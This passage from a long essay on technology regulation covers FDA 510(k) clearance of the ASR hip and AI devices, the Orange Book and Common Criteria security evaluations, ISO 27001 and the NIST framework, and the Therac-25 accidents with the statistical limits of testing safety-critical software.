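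In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ancestry of the ASR hip implant through 95 devices. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the earliest were three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had long since stopped using all three because patients needed revisions much more often than with other hips. The ASR also had what the researchers called a "split predicate", meaning that its surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them.

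Australia's national registry of joint replacements reported high revision rates for ASR hips in 2007 and again in 2008, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. Ardaugh and his colleagues wrote that the difference in revision rates between ASR and conventional hips was visible after nine months and then widened sharply. The FDA cleared the larger American sizes after the first of these reports. The ASR could still serve as a predicate despite the Australian figures, because no authority had ordered it off the market.

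DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010. UCSF, Redberg's university, says that metal-on-metal hips often needed repeat surgery at least four times as frequently as traditional ones. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) reports on 74 patients at one Chinese hospital who were followed for about seven years on average. Of these, 18 (24 percent) needed a revision. The group was small and the study had no comparison patients, but the result fits the registry's warning.

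The FDA could have closed this route much earlier. In 1990 Congress told it to schedule the move to premarket approval for the remaining Class III devices. In August 2001 an advisory panel recommended keeping metal-on-metal hips in Class III because there was too little information to write special controls for them. Yet until the FDA formally required premarket approval, Class III hips could go through 510(k), which required even less information. The agency proposed the change in January 2013 and completed it with FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016), 40 years after the original law and about 15 years after the panel's advice. Manufacturers had 90 days to submit evidence or stop selling.

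In the same order, the FDA declined a request to set limits for the amount of metal in patients' blood. It explained that laboratories got differing results and that nobody had definitively linked metal levels to how patients fared, a question it had ordered manufacturers to study in 2011. A blood limit might have sent some patients into unnecessary surgery and reassured others whose implants were failing, even though it would have looked more scientific than a comparison with an older hip implant.

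### What recalls can and cannot measure

The ASR is one bad case among thousands of clearances a year, so critics looked for evidence about the whole system. In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) checked how devices had reached the market for every recall from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered to involve a risk of death or serious harm. Of the 113 recalls, 80 (71 percent) were of devices with 510(k) clearance, 21 (19 percent) were of devices with premarket approval, and 8 were of devices exempt from review. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the system needed reform.

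According to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*, an FDA spokeswoman replied that the 80 recalls were a small number and "should be kept in perspective." Other defenders of 510(k) pointed to its low rate of serious recalls. If the FDA cleared 3,000 devices a year, 80 recalls in five years would indeed be a low rate, about one for every 190 clearances.

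The raw shares are also misleading. The Institute of Medicine estimated that about a third of devices entering the market came through 510(k) and only 1 percent through premarket approval. Relative to those shares, approved devices were several times more likely than cleared ones to have a serious recall. Premarket approval handles the most dangerous products, so this difference does not show that the process is harmful. A fair test would compare similar devices that took different routes, but Zuckerman's study did not do that. Its most informative finding is probably that 12 percent of the recalled 510(k) devices, or about ten, had risky or life-sustaining uses and should have gone through premarket approval.

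However, a low recall rate is weak evidence of safety. *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (Maisel, 2011) explains that a recall deals with a device problem that violates FDA law. A recall depends on someone noticing the problem and acting on it, and it is a poor measure of how many patients were hurt. The American ASR would have counted as a success in these statistics for about five years, while surgeons went on implanting it.

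The Institute of Medicine reached much the same view of the data. Its committee did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and said long use in clinics gave "at least a level of confidence" in the older Class II devices. But it found the information too poor to support firm conclusions about safety either way. It also concluded that 510(k) could not become a real test of safety and effectiveness while clearance depended on similarity to any earlier device.

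The committee therefore advised against spending more money on improving 510(k). It wanted Congress to replace the process for Class II devices with one that followed each device before and after sale. It admitted that nobody had enough information to design the replacement, and asked the FDA to collect it first. The FDA and the industry both opposed abandoning 510(k), according to FDAnews' *IOM* (2011), and the process survived.

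The committee had good reason to be cautious, but as with DES, the regulator kept the old rule because nobody had prepared a new one. Better data would have been the cheapest remedy. Australia's registry showed that one artificial hip was failing more often than the rest, without a theory of metal wear or a trial before sale.

### AI devices and changes approved in advance

Most medical AI in the United States now reaches patients through the same comparison with older devices. A July 2026 study in *Cureus* counted 1,430 devices on the FDA's list of AI products up to the end of 2025, of which 1,376 (96 percent) had 510(k) clearance, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (Laurent, 2026) gives a total of 1,614 entries by 5 September 2026, although the FDA warns that its list is incomplete.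 In the second quarter of 2026, the agency authorized 86 AI devices, 84 of them through 510(k), according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

The other two used the De Novo route, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate. The manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective. Later products can then use it as their predicate, so a chain that starts this way at least begins with evidence. Premarket approval is rare. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reported an earlier count of 16 premarket approvals and 36 De Novo authorizations among 1,247 AI devices.

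Comparison with an older device is harder to justify for AI than for a hip implant. Two programs can have the same intended use, such as finding bleeding on a brain scan, and make different mistakes because their developers trained them on data from different patients. George Siontis, a cardiologist at the University of Bern, and his colleagues examined the public evidence behind 903 AI devices. According to RAPS (2025), they thought it was hard to predict how the devices would perform over time and in wider use, and warned that a device tested in one country might do worse in another. AI devices can also have ordinary programming faults, like those in the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s.

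An AI developer may also want to retrain its program every few months, whereas an implanted metal hip keeps the same design. If the FDA requires a new application for every significant update, patients may wait longer for improvements, but if it requires none, the program in use will soon differ from the one it reviewed.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and how the changes could affect patients. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The agency issued guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

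A hypothetical program finds 93 percent of bleeds on brain scans and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of healthy ones. Its maker wants to retrain it every year. The plan requires testing each new version on 1,000 new scans, 400 of them with bleeds, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Each version must find at least 93 percent of the bleeds and raise false alarms on no more than 5 percent of the healthy scans.

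The first retrained version finds 380 of the 400 bleeds (95 percent) and raises 24 false alarms on the 600 healthy scans (4 percent), so the maker can release it. The next finds 384 bleeds but raises 48 false alarms (8 percent), so the maker has to hold it back, even though some doctors might prefer it. Looking for tumours as well would be a new use outside the plan, so the maker would need to submit a new application.

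The fixed limits prevent drift. If the plan had let each version be one percentage point worse than the last, the program could have fallen from 93 to 88 percent in five updates while passing every test. Congress guarded against a related problem in the 2022 law that authorized these plans. Under that law, a competitor that uses such a device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not with a later update.

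However, a plan's value depends on the quality of its test. Scans from this year's hospitals may not resemble next year's, and finding more bleeds helps patients only if doctors then treat them better. Few manufacturers have used a plan so far. According to IntuitionLabs, 10.2 percent of the AI devices the FDA cleared in 2025 had one, which would be about 30 products.

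## Computer security from graded evaluations to a voluntary framework, 1983 to 2026

In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense began grading the security of commercial computers and ran into the problem of products that change after approval. It had been interested in computer security since the late 1960s, when military offices started letting several people use one machine at the same time. Before that, an office could lock the computer in a vault. On a shared machine, only the operating system, the program that runs all the others, kept a user without a security clearance away from secret files. A task force warned in 1970 that no existing technology could do this reliably, as Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Lipner reviewed the department's criteria and later led Microsoft's secure development team.

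The Department of Defense first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and grade products that computer companies were already selling. A new centre at NSA issued the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, in August 1983. The revised version (Department of Defense, 1985) was mandatory throughout the department.

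### The access-control model

In 1972 a panel of experts proposed that every secure computer should contain a "reference monitor", a mechanism that would check every attempt to reach data, protect itself from tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse completely. Its rules came largely from a mathematical model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published in 1973. In that model, each program runs with its user's clearance, and each file carries a label such as Secret. A program may not read files labelled above its clearance or write to files labelled below it.

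The model bans writing downward because even a general trusted to write an unclassified memo might run a program with hidden code that copies Top Secret text into a file anyone can read. The ban blocks the copy whatever the program does. Such controls are called mandatory because the owner of a file cannot waive them, whereas under discretionary controls the owner decides who may read the file.

Early experience suggested that people would find mandatory controls hard to work with. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Marvin Schaefer recalls ADEPT-50, a system the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file the highest classification of any file the user had opened in that session, and only people allowed to see all of those files could open the new one. Someone who read several secret files and then wrote a routine note could end up with a note that no colleague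 could open. According to Lipner, the Naval Research Laboratory later tried the Bell-LaPadula rules on military email and found the system almost unusable.

Designers coped by exempting some programs from the rules, but then a proof that the rules kept secrets safe no longer covered the whole system. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe a further gap, the covert channel. A program that cannot write to a low-level file might still send a message by keeping the processor busy to signal a one and idle to signal a zero. Engineers found such channels practically impossible to eliminate. The Orange Book rested on an unusually exact theory that fitted real computers poorly.

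### Seven classes, and few buyers for the best

The criteria covered both features and assurance. A feature is something the system does, such as asking for a password. Assurance is the evidence that the feature works and that nobody can get around it. Classes B3 and A1 required the same features, but A1 required more assurance. To reach it, the manufacturer also had to specify the design mathematically and show that it agreed with a formal model of the security rules.

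The table combines the class descriptions in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) with Lipner's counts of completed evaluations. The counts include several versions of some products.

| Class | Main additions | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None: the product failed to reach a higher class | not counted |
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, audit records, no access to data left in reused storage | 32 |
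| B1 | Labels and mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | Formal model of the rules, structured design, attention to covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | Reference monitor small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical specification and analysis of the design | 4 |

The department expected manufacturers to pass C2 quickly, treat B1 as "training wheels", and then build the stronger systems it wanted. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security product in 1990 because too few customers wanted it, and no other major manufacturer took one through evaluation after that. Higher ratings required more features as well as more assurance, so a bank that wanted strong evidence for ordinary access controls also had to pay for military labels it didn't need. The department had already lowered its aims with a 1987 policy that required agencies with national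 security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

The evaluations were also slower and less predictable than manufacturers had expected. Early drafts of the criteria had named real systems as examples of each class, but the published version did not. Evaluators who had not written the criteria then had to decide what phrases such as "named objects" covered. They and the manufacturers argued about this in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. One entry defined "security relevant" as anything that "the evaluation community feels may be relevant". Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents even for classes C2 and B1. Manufacturers hired people to write these documents, which their own engineers did not use.

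The National Research Council concluded in 1991 that the Orange Book was only an interim stage. It found that the book put too much emphasis on secrecy and too little on preventing unauthorized changes to data, which matters more to a bank. It also criticized the book for giving manufacturers no credit for security beyond the listed requirements and for barely dealing with networks. Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, confirms that its classes were aimed at stand-alone computers, though many of those who wrote it thought the principles would carry over to networks.

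### Windows NT and the cost of changing a product

A rating applied only to the exact version that the evaluators had examined, but many manufacturers released a new version every few months, according to *Rating Maintenance Phase Program* (Hammer, 1989). This official guide describes a scheme meant to solve the problem. The manufacturer agreed a procedure for changes in advance and had specially trained employees check the security effects of each change. The centre could then extend the rating to the new version without a full evaluation. The FDA now lets manufacturers update AI devices under a similar agreed plan.

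The scheme covered only classes C1, C2 and B1. A product in a higher class needed a new evaluation for every version, so manufacturers had the strongest reason not to update the products meant for the most sensitive data.

Microsoft began the evaluation of its Windows NT operating system in 1992. The centre gave version 3.5 a C2 rating in June 1995, a few weeks after Microsoft had released version 3.51. The rating covered the system only on stand-alone machines, although Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* advertised Windows NT Server as a "network operating system". The overview acknowledged that the evaluation of the system's networking was still under way.

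Windows NT 4.0 received its C2 rating in December 1999, this time for networked use as well, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). It had been on sale for more than three years, and Windows 2000 replaced it less than three months later, so customers who insisted on a rated product had to buy one that was nearly obsolete. The rating did provide some evidence of how well the features worked, because the evaluators had read source code and design documents and retested the product after corrections.

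### What the Windows 2000 certificate proved

European governments had meanwhile written their own criteria, and manufacturers that sold on both sides of the Atlantic needed two evaluations. The Common Criteria replaced both schemes around 1999 and separated features from assurance. A protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, and a security target lists what the manufacturer claims for its own product. An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, shows how thoroughly a laboratory has checked those claims.

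A high level is therefore useful only if the claims are the right ones. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, which Microsoft "heavily touted", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University who was building a rival operating system, pointed out in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that the laboratory had used a profile designed for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The profile covered accidental or casual attempts to get in and explicitly excluded determined attackers. Shapiro told readers that such a computer should not be connected to the internet, and claimed that evaluators at EAL4 did not have to look at the software at all.

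That last claim was wrong, as Jarvis (2004) showed in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* by quoting the evaluators' manual. At EAL4, evaluators had to examine a sample of the code, run some tests of their own, and look for weaknesses that an attacker of low ability could exploit. Jarvis agreed with Shapiro about the profile, however, and added that it was derived from the Orange Book's C2 class of 1985. The certificate was decent evidence that Windows 2000 met requirements that were 17 years out of date.

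In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread to computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. The certificate covered Windows 2000 with one particular set of updates, so a buyer who wanted to keep the certified version could not install the new patch and stayed vulnerable to the worm. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2012) still classed a certified product with bug fixes as a "changed" product, which needed a maintenance process before the certificate applied to it.

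### An audit without outcome data

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the American evaluations in its report *Information Assurance* (2006). Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits, most often help in choosing what to buy. Ten complained that the listed products were not the latest versions. Officials told the auditors that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes, though a manufacturer could remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it.

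Nobody knew whether these fixes made attacks less likely to succeed. The programme had never collected data on the flaws that laboratories found, partly because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with manufacturers. GAO recommended that the programme consider publishing summary figures. Officials agreed but spent their limited budget on other changes, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

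Experts outside the programme were mostly unimpressed. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told GCN (2007) that the effort was not worth the money. Shapiro was milder, calling evaluation "no worse than any other inspection process" but not cost-effective. Lipner writes that once independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones. He gives no figures but cites a 2008 talk at the Common Criteria's own conference.

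In 2012 the member countries agreed to write shared profiles for particular types of product, so that different laboratories would get comparable results. Two countries objected to a plan to limit recognition of other certificates to EAL2, according to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), but the plan went ahead. Since September 2014, members have recognized each other's certificates only if they follow a shared profile or go no higher than EAL2, with an exception for procedures to fix flaws, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's information security agency. The previous limit was EAL4. Also in 2014, the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

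The new profiles require specific features and tests that check for them. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) has gone through four revisions since a major rewrite in 2015, so it is much easier to update than the requirements inherited from C2. The tests are more repeatable than an evaluator's judgement of a design document. But like the tests of DES chips, they check that a product follows its specification, not that it is secure.

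### From British advice to an international standard

Even a well-designed product is insecure if its owner never installs updates or gives every employee an administrator's password. In 1993 the British government and a group of large companies published advice for organizations on such matters, and the British Standards Institution issued it as BS 7799 in 1995. The code recommended measures such as naming someone responsible for security, making backups and removing the accounts of employees who leave. A second part, published in 1998, set out requirements for a management system that an auditor could certify.

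Britain then submitted the first part to ISO and IEC under their fast-track procedure, which sends an existing document to a vote without the usual drafting by an international working group. It passed in 2000 and became ISO/IEC 17799. Several national bodies, including the American one, opposed it. Critics argued that a list of good practices lacked the precision of a technical standard, since an assessor could not measure, for example, whether a company had given its staff "appropriate" training. Supporters replied that companies needed a common list right away, especially when they shared data with suppliers.

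The critics were right about the measurement, but the vague wording made the text fairly easy to change. ISO and IEC began revising it almost at once and published a new edition in 2005, the year the British management system became ISO/IEC 27001. They later renumbered the code ISO/IEC 27002. Its 2022 edition has 93 controls, down from 133 in 2005.

An organization seeking certification to ISO/IEC 27001 assesses its own risks, chooses controls and explains why it has left any out. An auditor checks that it has done this and follows its own rules. The organization also decides which of its activities the certificate covers, so a certificate for one data centre does not cover the laptops at head office. As with the Common Criteria, a buyer learns little from the certificate without reading what the holder claimed.

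### A framework without a pass mark

In 2013, after Congress failed to pass a cybersecurity law, President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for critical infrastructure such as power and water. NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014. It grouped desired outcomes under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function has categories and more specific outcomes, with references to other standards that explain how to achieve them. Version 1.1 (2018) expanded the material on suppliers. Version 2.0 (2024) added a sixth function, govern, and was written for organizations of every kind.

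A profile is a list of the outcomes an organization has achieved or wants to achieve. A water company, for example, might record in its current profile that it backs up its control software but has never tried to restore it. Its target profile might call for a successful restoration every three months. The company compares the two profiles and decides what to spend on closing the gap. The framework also has four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", which describe how systematically an organization manages risk, but an organization in a high tier can still have weak defences.

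NIST let each organization choose its own security target, because a power station and a bakery face different attackers and nobody could measure how much security was enough for either. As a result, an organization cannot fail the framework, and two companies that both "use" it may have very different security.

The framework nevertheless became expected practice. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to the framework or to one of several other standards, including the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Judges may therefore have to decide what counts as conforming to the framework, which has no pass mark. NIST later chose a similar structure for its AI Risk Management Framework.

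In August 2026 NIST released a draft guide to using generative AI with the Cybersecurity Framework. It contains ready-made prompts for reviewing policies and drafting current and target profiles (Vance, 2026, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*). These could save small organizations a lot of work, but they could also make a well-written profile weaker evidence that anyone at the organization has thought about the risks.

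### Whether the controls reduce losses

The best-known figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a certificate that the British government introduced in 2014. The government says that organizations with the certificate's five technical controls in place make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. The controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, the organization fills in a questionnaire, and a higher level adds a technical audit.

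Much of that difference could come from the kind of organization that applies. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and careful firms make one claim per 100 firms each year while careless firms make eight. If 90 percent of certified firms are careful, certified firms make 1.7 claims per 100. If only 30 percent of uncertified firms are careful, they make 5.9. Certified firms would then make 71 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones.

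Selection can also hide a real benefit. A bank attracts more attacks than a bakery and spends more on security, so a simple comparison may make security spending look like a cause of break-ins. Woods and Böhme found studies with this kind of result in their review, *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021). When researchers accounted for how exposed each organization was and how many attackers it faced, better security was associated with fewer compromises.

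*Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Companies that "hardened" their systems, for example by switching off functions they did not need, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, helped only when a company used it for all important access. That pattern makes sense if the control works, since an attacker needs only one unprotected entrance. But companies answered the questionnaire to obtain insurance, so they had a reason to overstate their security, and the careful ones probably took many other precautions too.

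Other researchers have reduced the selection problem. A team at Lancaster University examined whether attackers could use 200 known vulnerabilities against typical small-business networks with and without the Cyber Essentials controls. The controls fully or partly blocked nearly all of them. Since the researchers decided which networks had the controls, careful management cannot explain the result, though real attackers may choose other methods. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Microsoft researchers looked separately at accounts whose passwords had already leaked, so all faced a similar danger. They estimated that a second proof of identity cut these accounts' risk of compromise by more than 98 percent. Microsoft sells such a service, and users who switch it on may be more careful in other ways, but selection alone is unlikely to explain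 such a large effect.

The evidence is therefore good for a few specific technical controls and much weaker for the management systems around them. None of these studies shows that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a higher framework tier reduces losses. A management system might still help by making sure someone installs the updates.

### The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union is again making product security a legal duty, for a far wider range of products than the Orange Book covered. Its Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, from smart door locks and routers to browsers and operating systems. In February 2025 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards supporting the Act. The first came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others were in preparation, according to the Commission's *First European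 standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

This first standard sets general principles for managing security from a product's design until the end of its life. It covers maintenance after sale, which the Orange Book's evaluators had to add through a separate scheme. The Commission expects it to make manufacturers' processes more "systematic and auditable", so it consists largely of process criteria. The later standards will set detailed requirements for each type of product, and the committees can base these on the better evidence for specific controls.

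## Safety-critical software after the Therac-25 accidents, 1985 to 2026

Software can also injure people when nobody is attacking it. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven machines. The FDA had allowed the Therac-25 onto the market based on a comparison with older devices. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

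The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the machine fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target to make X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the stronger beam might reach a patient with no target or filter in the way.

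An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam from starting in that state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for these checks.

### A fast typist and a one-byte counter

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned the cursor to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The Therac-25 needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

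The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was far too low. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads, an older unit of radiation dose, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same thing happened to another patient in Tyler, who died within a month. AECL could not reproduce the error until the hospital's physicist, who had worked out how to do so with the operator, explained that the typing had to be fast.

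The January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. During setup the program ran one routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter was one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable in a position meant only for aligning the patient with a light. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

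The Therac-20 contained the same error in its data-entry software as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class began making unusual corrections. The physicist there found the cause only after hearing about the Tyler accidents. Nobody had been hurt, because the machine's protective circuits had stopped the beam every time. The Therac-25 lacked these interlocks, so comparing the two machines shows the interlocks' effect more clearly than accident records usually allow.

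### The maker's numbers

AECL had analysed the Therac-25's safety in 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it and gives each a probability. AECL left programming errors out of the analysis on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL justified neither number in its report.

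After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. Its engineers could not make the switch fail, but they redesigned the mechanism and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. That December a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the machine could have caused it, and he cited AECL's figure. If the staff had been more suspicious, someone might have found the software errors before the deaths in Tyler.

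After the accidents, AECL produced a further analysis that did include software. It used a "generic failure rate" of one in 10,000 per hour for every software event, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar in the same investigation. Leveson and Turner compared this to assuming that every kind of failure in a car is equally likely.

FDA staff concluded that they could not find every way the software might fail. They required a hardware interlock on the turntable, and AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. There was already evidence from the Therac-20 that such hardware worked, and with these design criteria the FDA did not have to estimate how reliable the software was.

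### Why testing runs out

A performance criterion for software would set a maximum failure rate and require a test showing that the product met it. For airliners, regulators required that a system cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this limit reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But the requirement excluded software faults because nobody knew how to show that software met it.

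A short calculation shows why. Suppose a program fails with probability *p* on each trial, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs a clean run so long that a program with a rate of *p* would manage it at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

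Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so the tester needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, to show that a program's failure rate is below one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the Therac-25 software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no dangerous failures, those hours would have shown only that such failures happened less than once in 900 hours. Showing a rate below one in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand. If the program fails during that time, the programmers have to correct it and start the count again.

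Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system allowed one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A tester with one unit would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail once. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a tester who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds that it will run for a billion hours, the tester would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

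Engineers avoid such long tests for a steel tank by overloading it. A tank that holds water at 3 megapascals will also hold it at 2. Software has no equivalent test, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. The Therac-25's counter, for example, worked on 255 passes and failed on the 256th.

Simulation only partly solves the problem of testing software to the required reliability. It can run faster than real time, and Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could be tested to the required level in 16 days. On the same assumptions, testing a flight control system, which receives about ten inputs a second, would take more than a million years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible,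 but pointed out that the tester must then trust the simulator and the program that checks the results.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Proving that the versions in a particular system fail independently would take as long as testing the whole system.

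The most practical response to the limits of testing is to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that failure rate with about 30,000 demands without a failure, and separate equipment has to provide the rest of the protection. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who only follow a standard in that case may miss chances to reduce risk. The limits of testing therefore justify process criteria for systems with the strictest reliability requirements, but do little to justify using process criteria alone for systems with modest ones.

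### Standards that grade the process

DO-178, the aviation industry's software guidelines, acknowledged that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so it specified good practice and documentation instead of a numerical target. Littlewood and Strigini summarized this position as requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Brian Perry, a British aviation official quoted in *Design for Validation*, conceded that his authority had certified the Airbus A320 but could not fully verify its software.

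IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, first appeared in the late 1990s and had a second edition in 2010. The developer analyses the hazards, decides how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and assigns the function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that runs continuously, level 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. By the rule of three, a hundred units would have to run for about four months without a dangerous failure to demonstrate level 1, and for more than 340 years to demonstrate level 4.

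Engineers can calculate how often hardware will wear out or break at random, but IEC 61508 has no such calculation for mistakes in a new program. The safety integrity level instead determines which techniques programmers should use. The standard recommends formal methods, which describe and check a program mathematically, at levels 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at level 4. Developers who skip a highly recommended technique must explain why. An assessor examines the hazard analysis, the completed tables of techniques, the test and review records, and evidence that the staff are competent.

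Following the prescribed development practices does not establish that software meets its target failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini called relying on such practices reasonable in principle but found "little hard evidence" that they worked. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what a system's integrity level showed about its actual reliability. They also noted that careful programming mainly raises the chance that a program has no faults, and does not show that a program with faults will stay below a given failure rate.

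ISO 14971, one of two related standards that medical device makers use, covers risk management for the whole device. It was first published in 2000 and revised in 2019. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risks, and keeps collecting information after sale. It should first try to make the design itself safe, then use protective devices, and rely on warnings last. The standard sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the manufacturer sets its own. An auditor examines a risk management file that links each hazard to a control and to evidence that the control works.

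IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers medical device software. The manufacturer puts the software in class A if it cannot cause injury, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. All three classes need a development plan, written requirements and a procedure for handling reported problems. Class C also needs a detailed design for each unit of the program. Its acceptance criteria should cover, where relevant, the order of events (the kind of fault found in Tyler) and values at the edge of their range (the kind found in Yakima).

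IEC 62304 also treats probability much more cautiously than AECL did. Manufacturers classifying software must assume that it will fail, then consider what harm would follow and whether anything outside the software would prevent it. A radiotherapy machine with independent interlocks can therefore justify a lower class than one without them. An auditor can trace a hazard through the requirements, code and tests, but complete records do not show that the tests would have caught the Therac-25 fault triggered by fast typing.

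### The National Research Council's alternative

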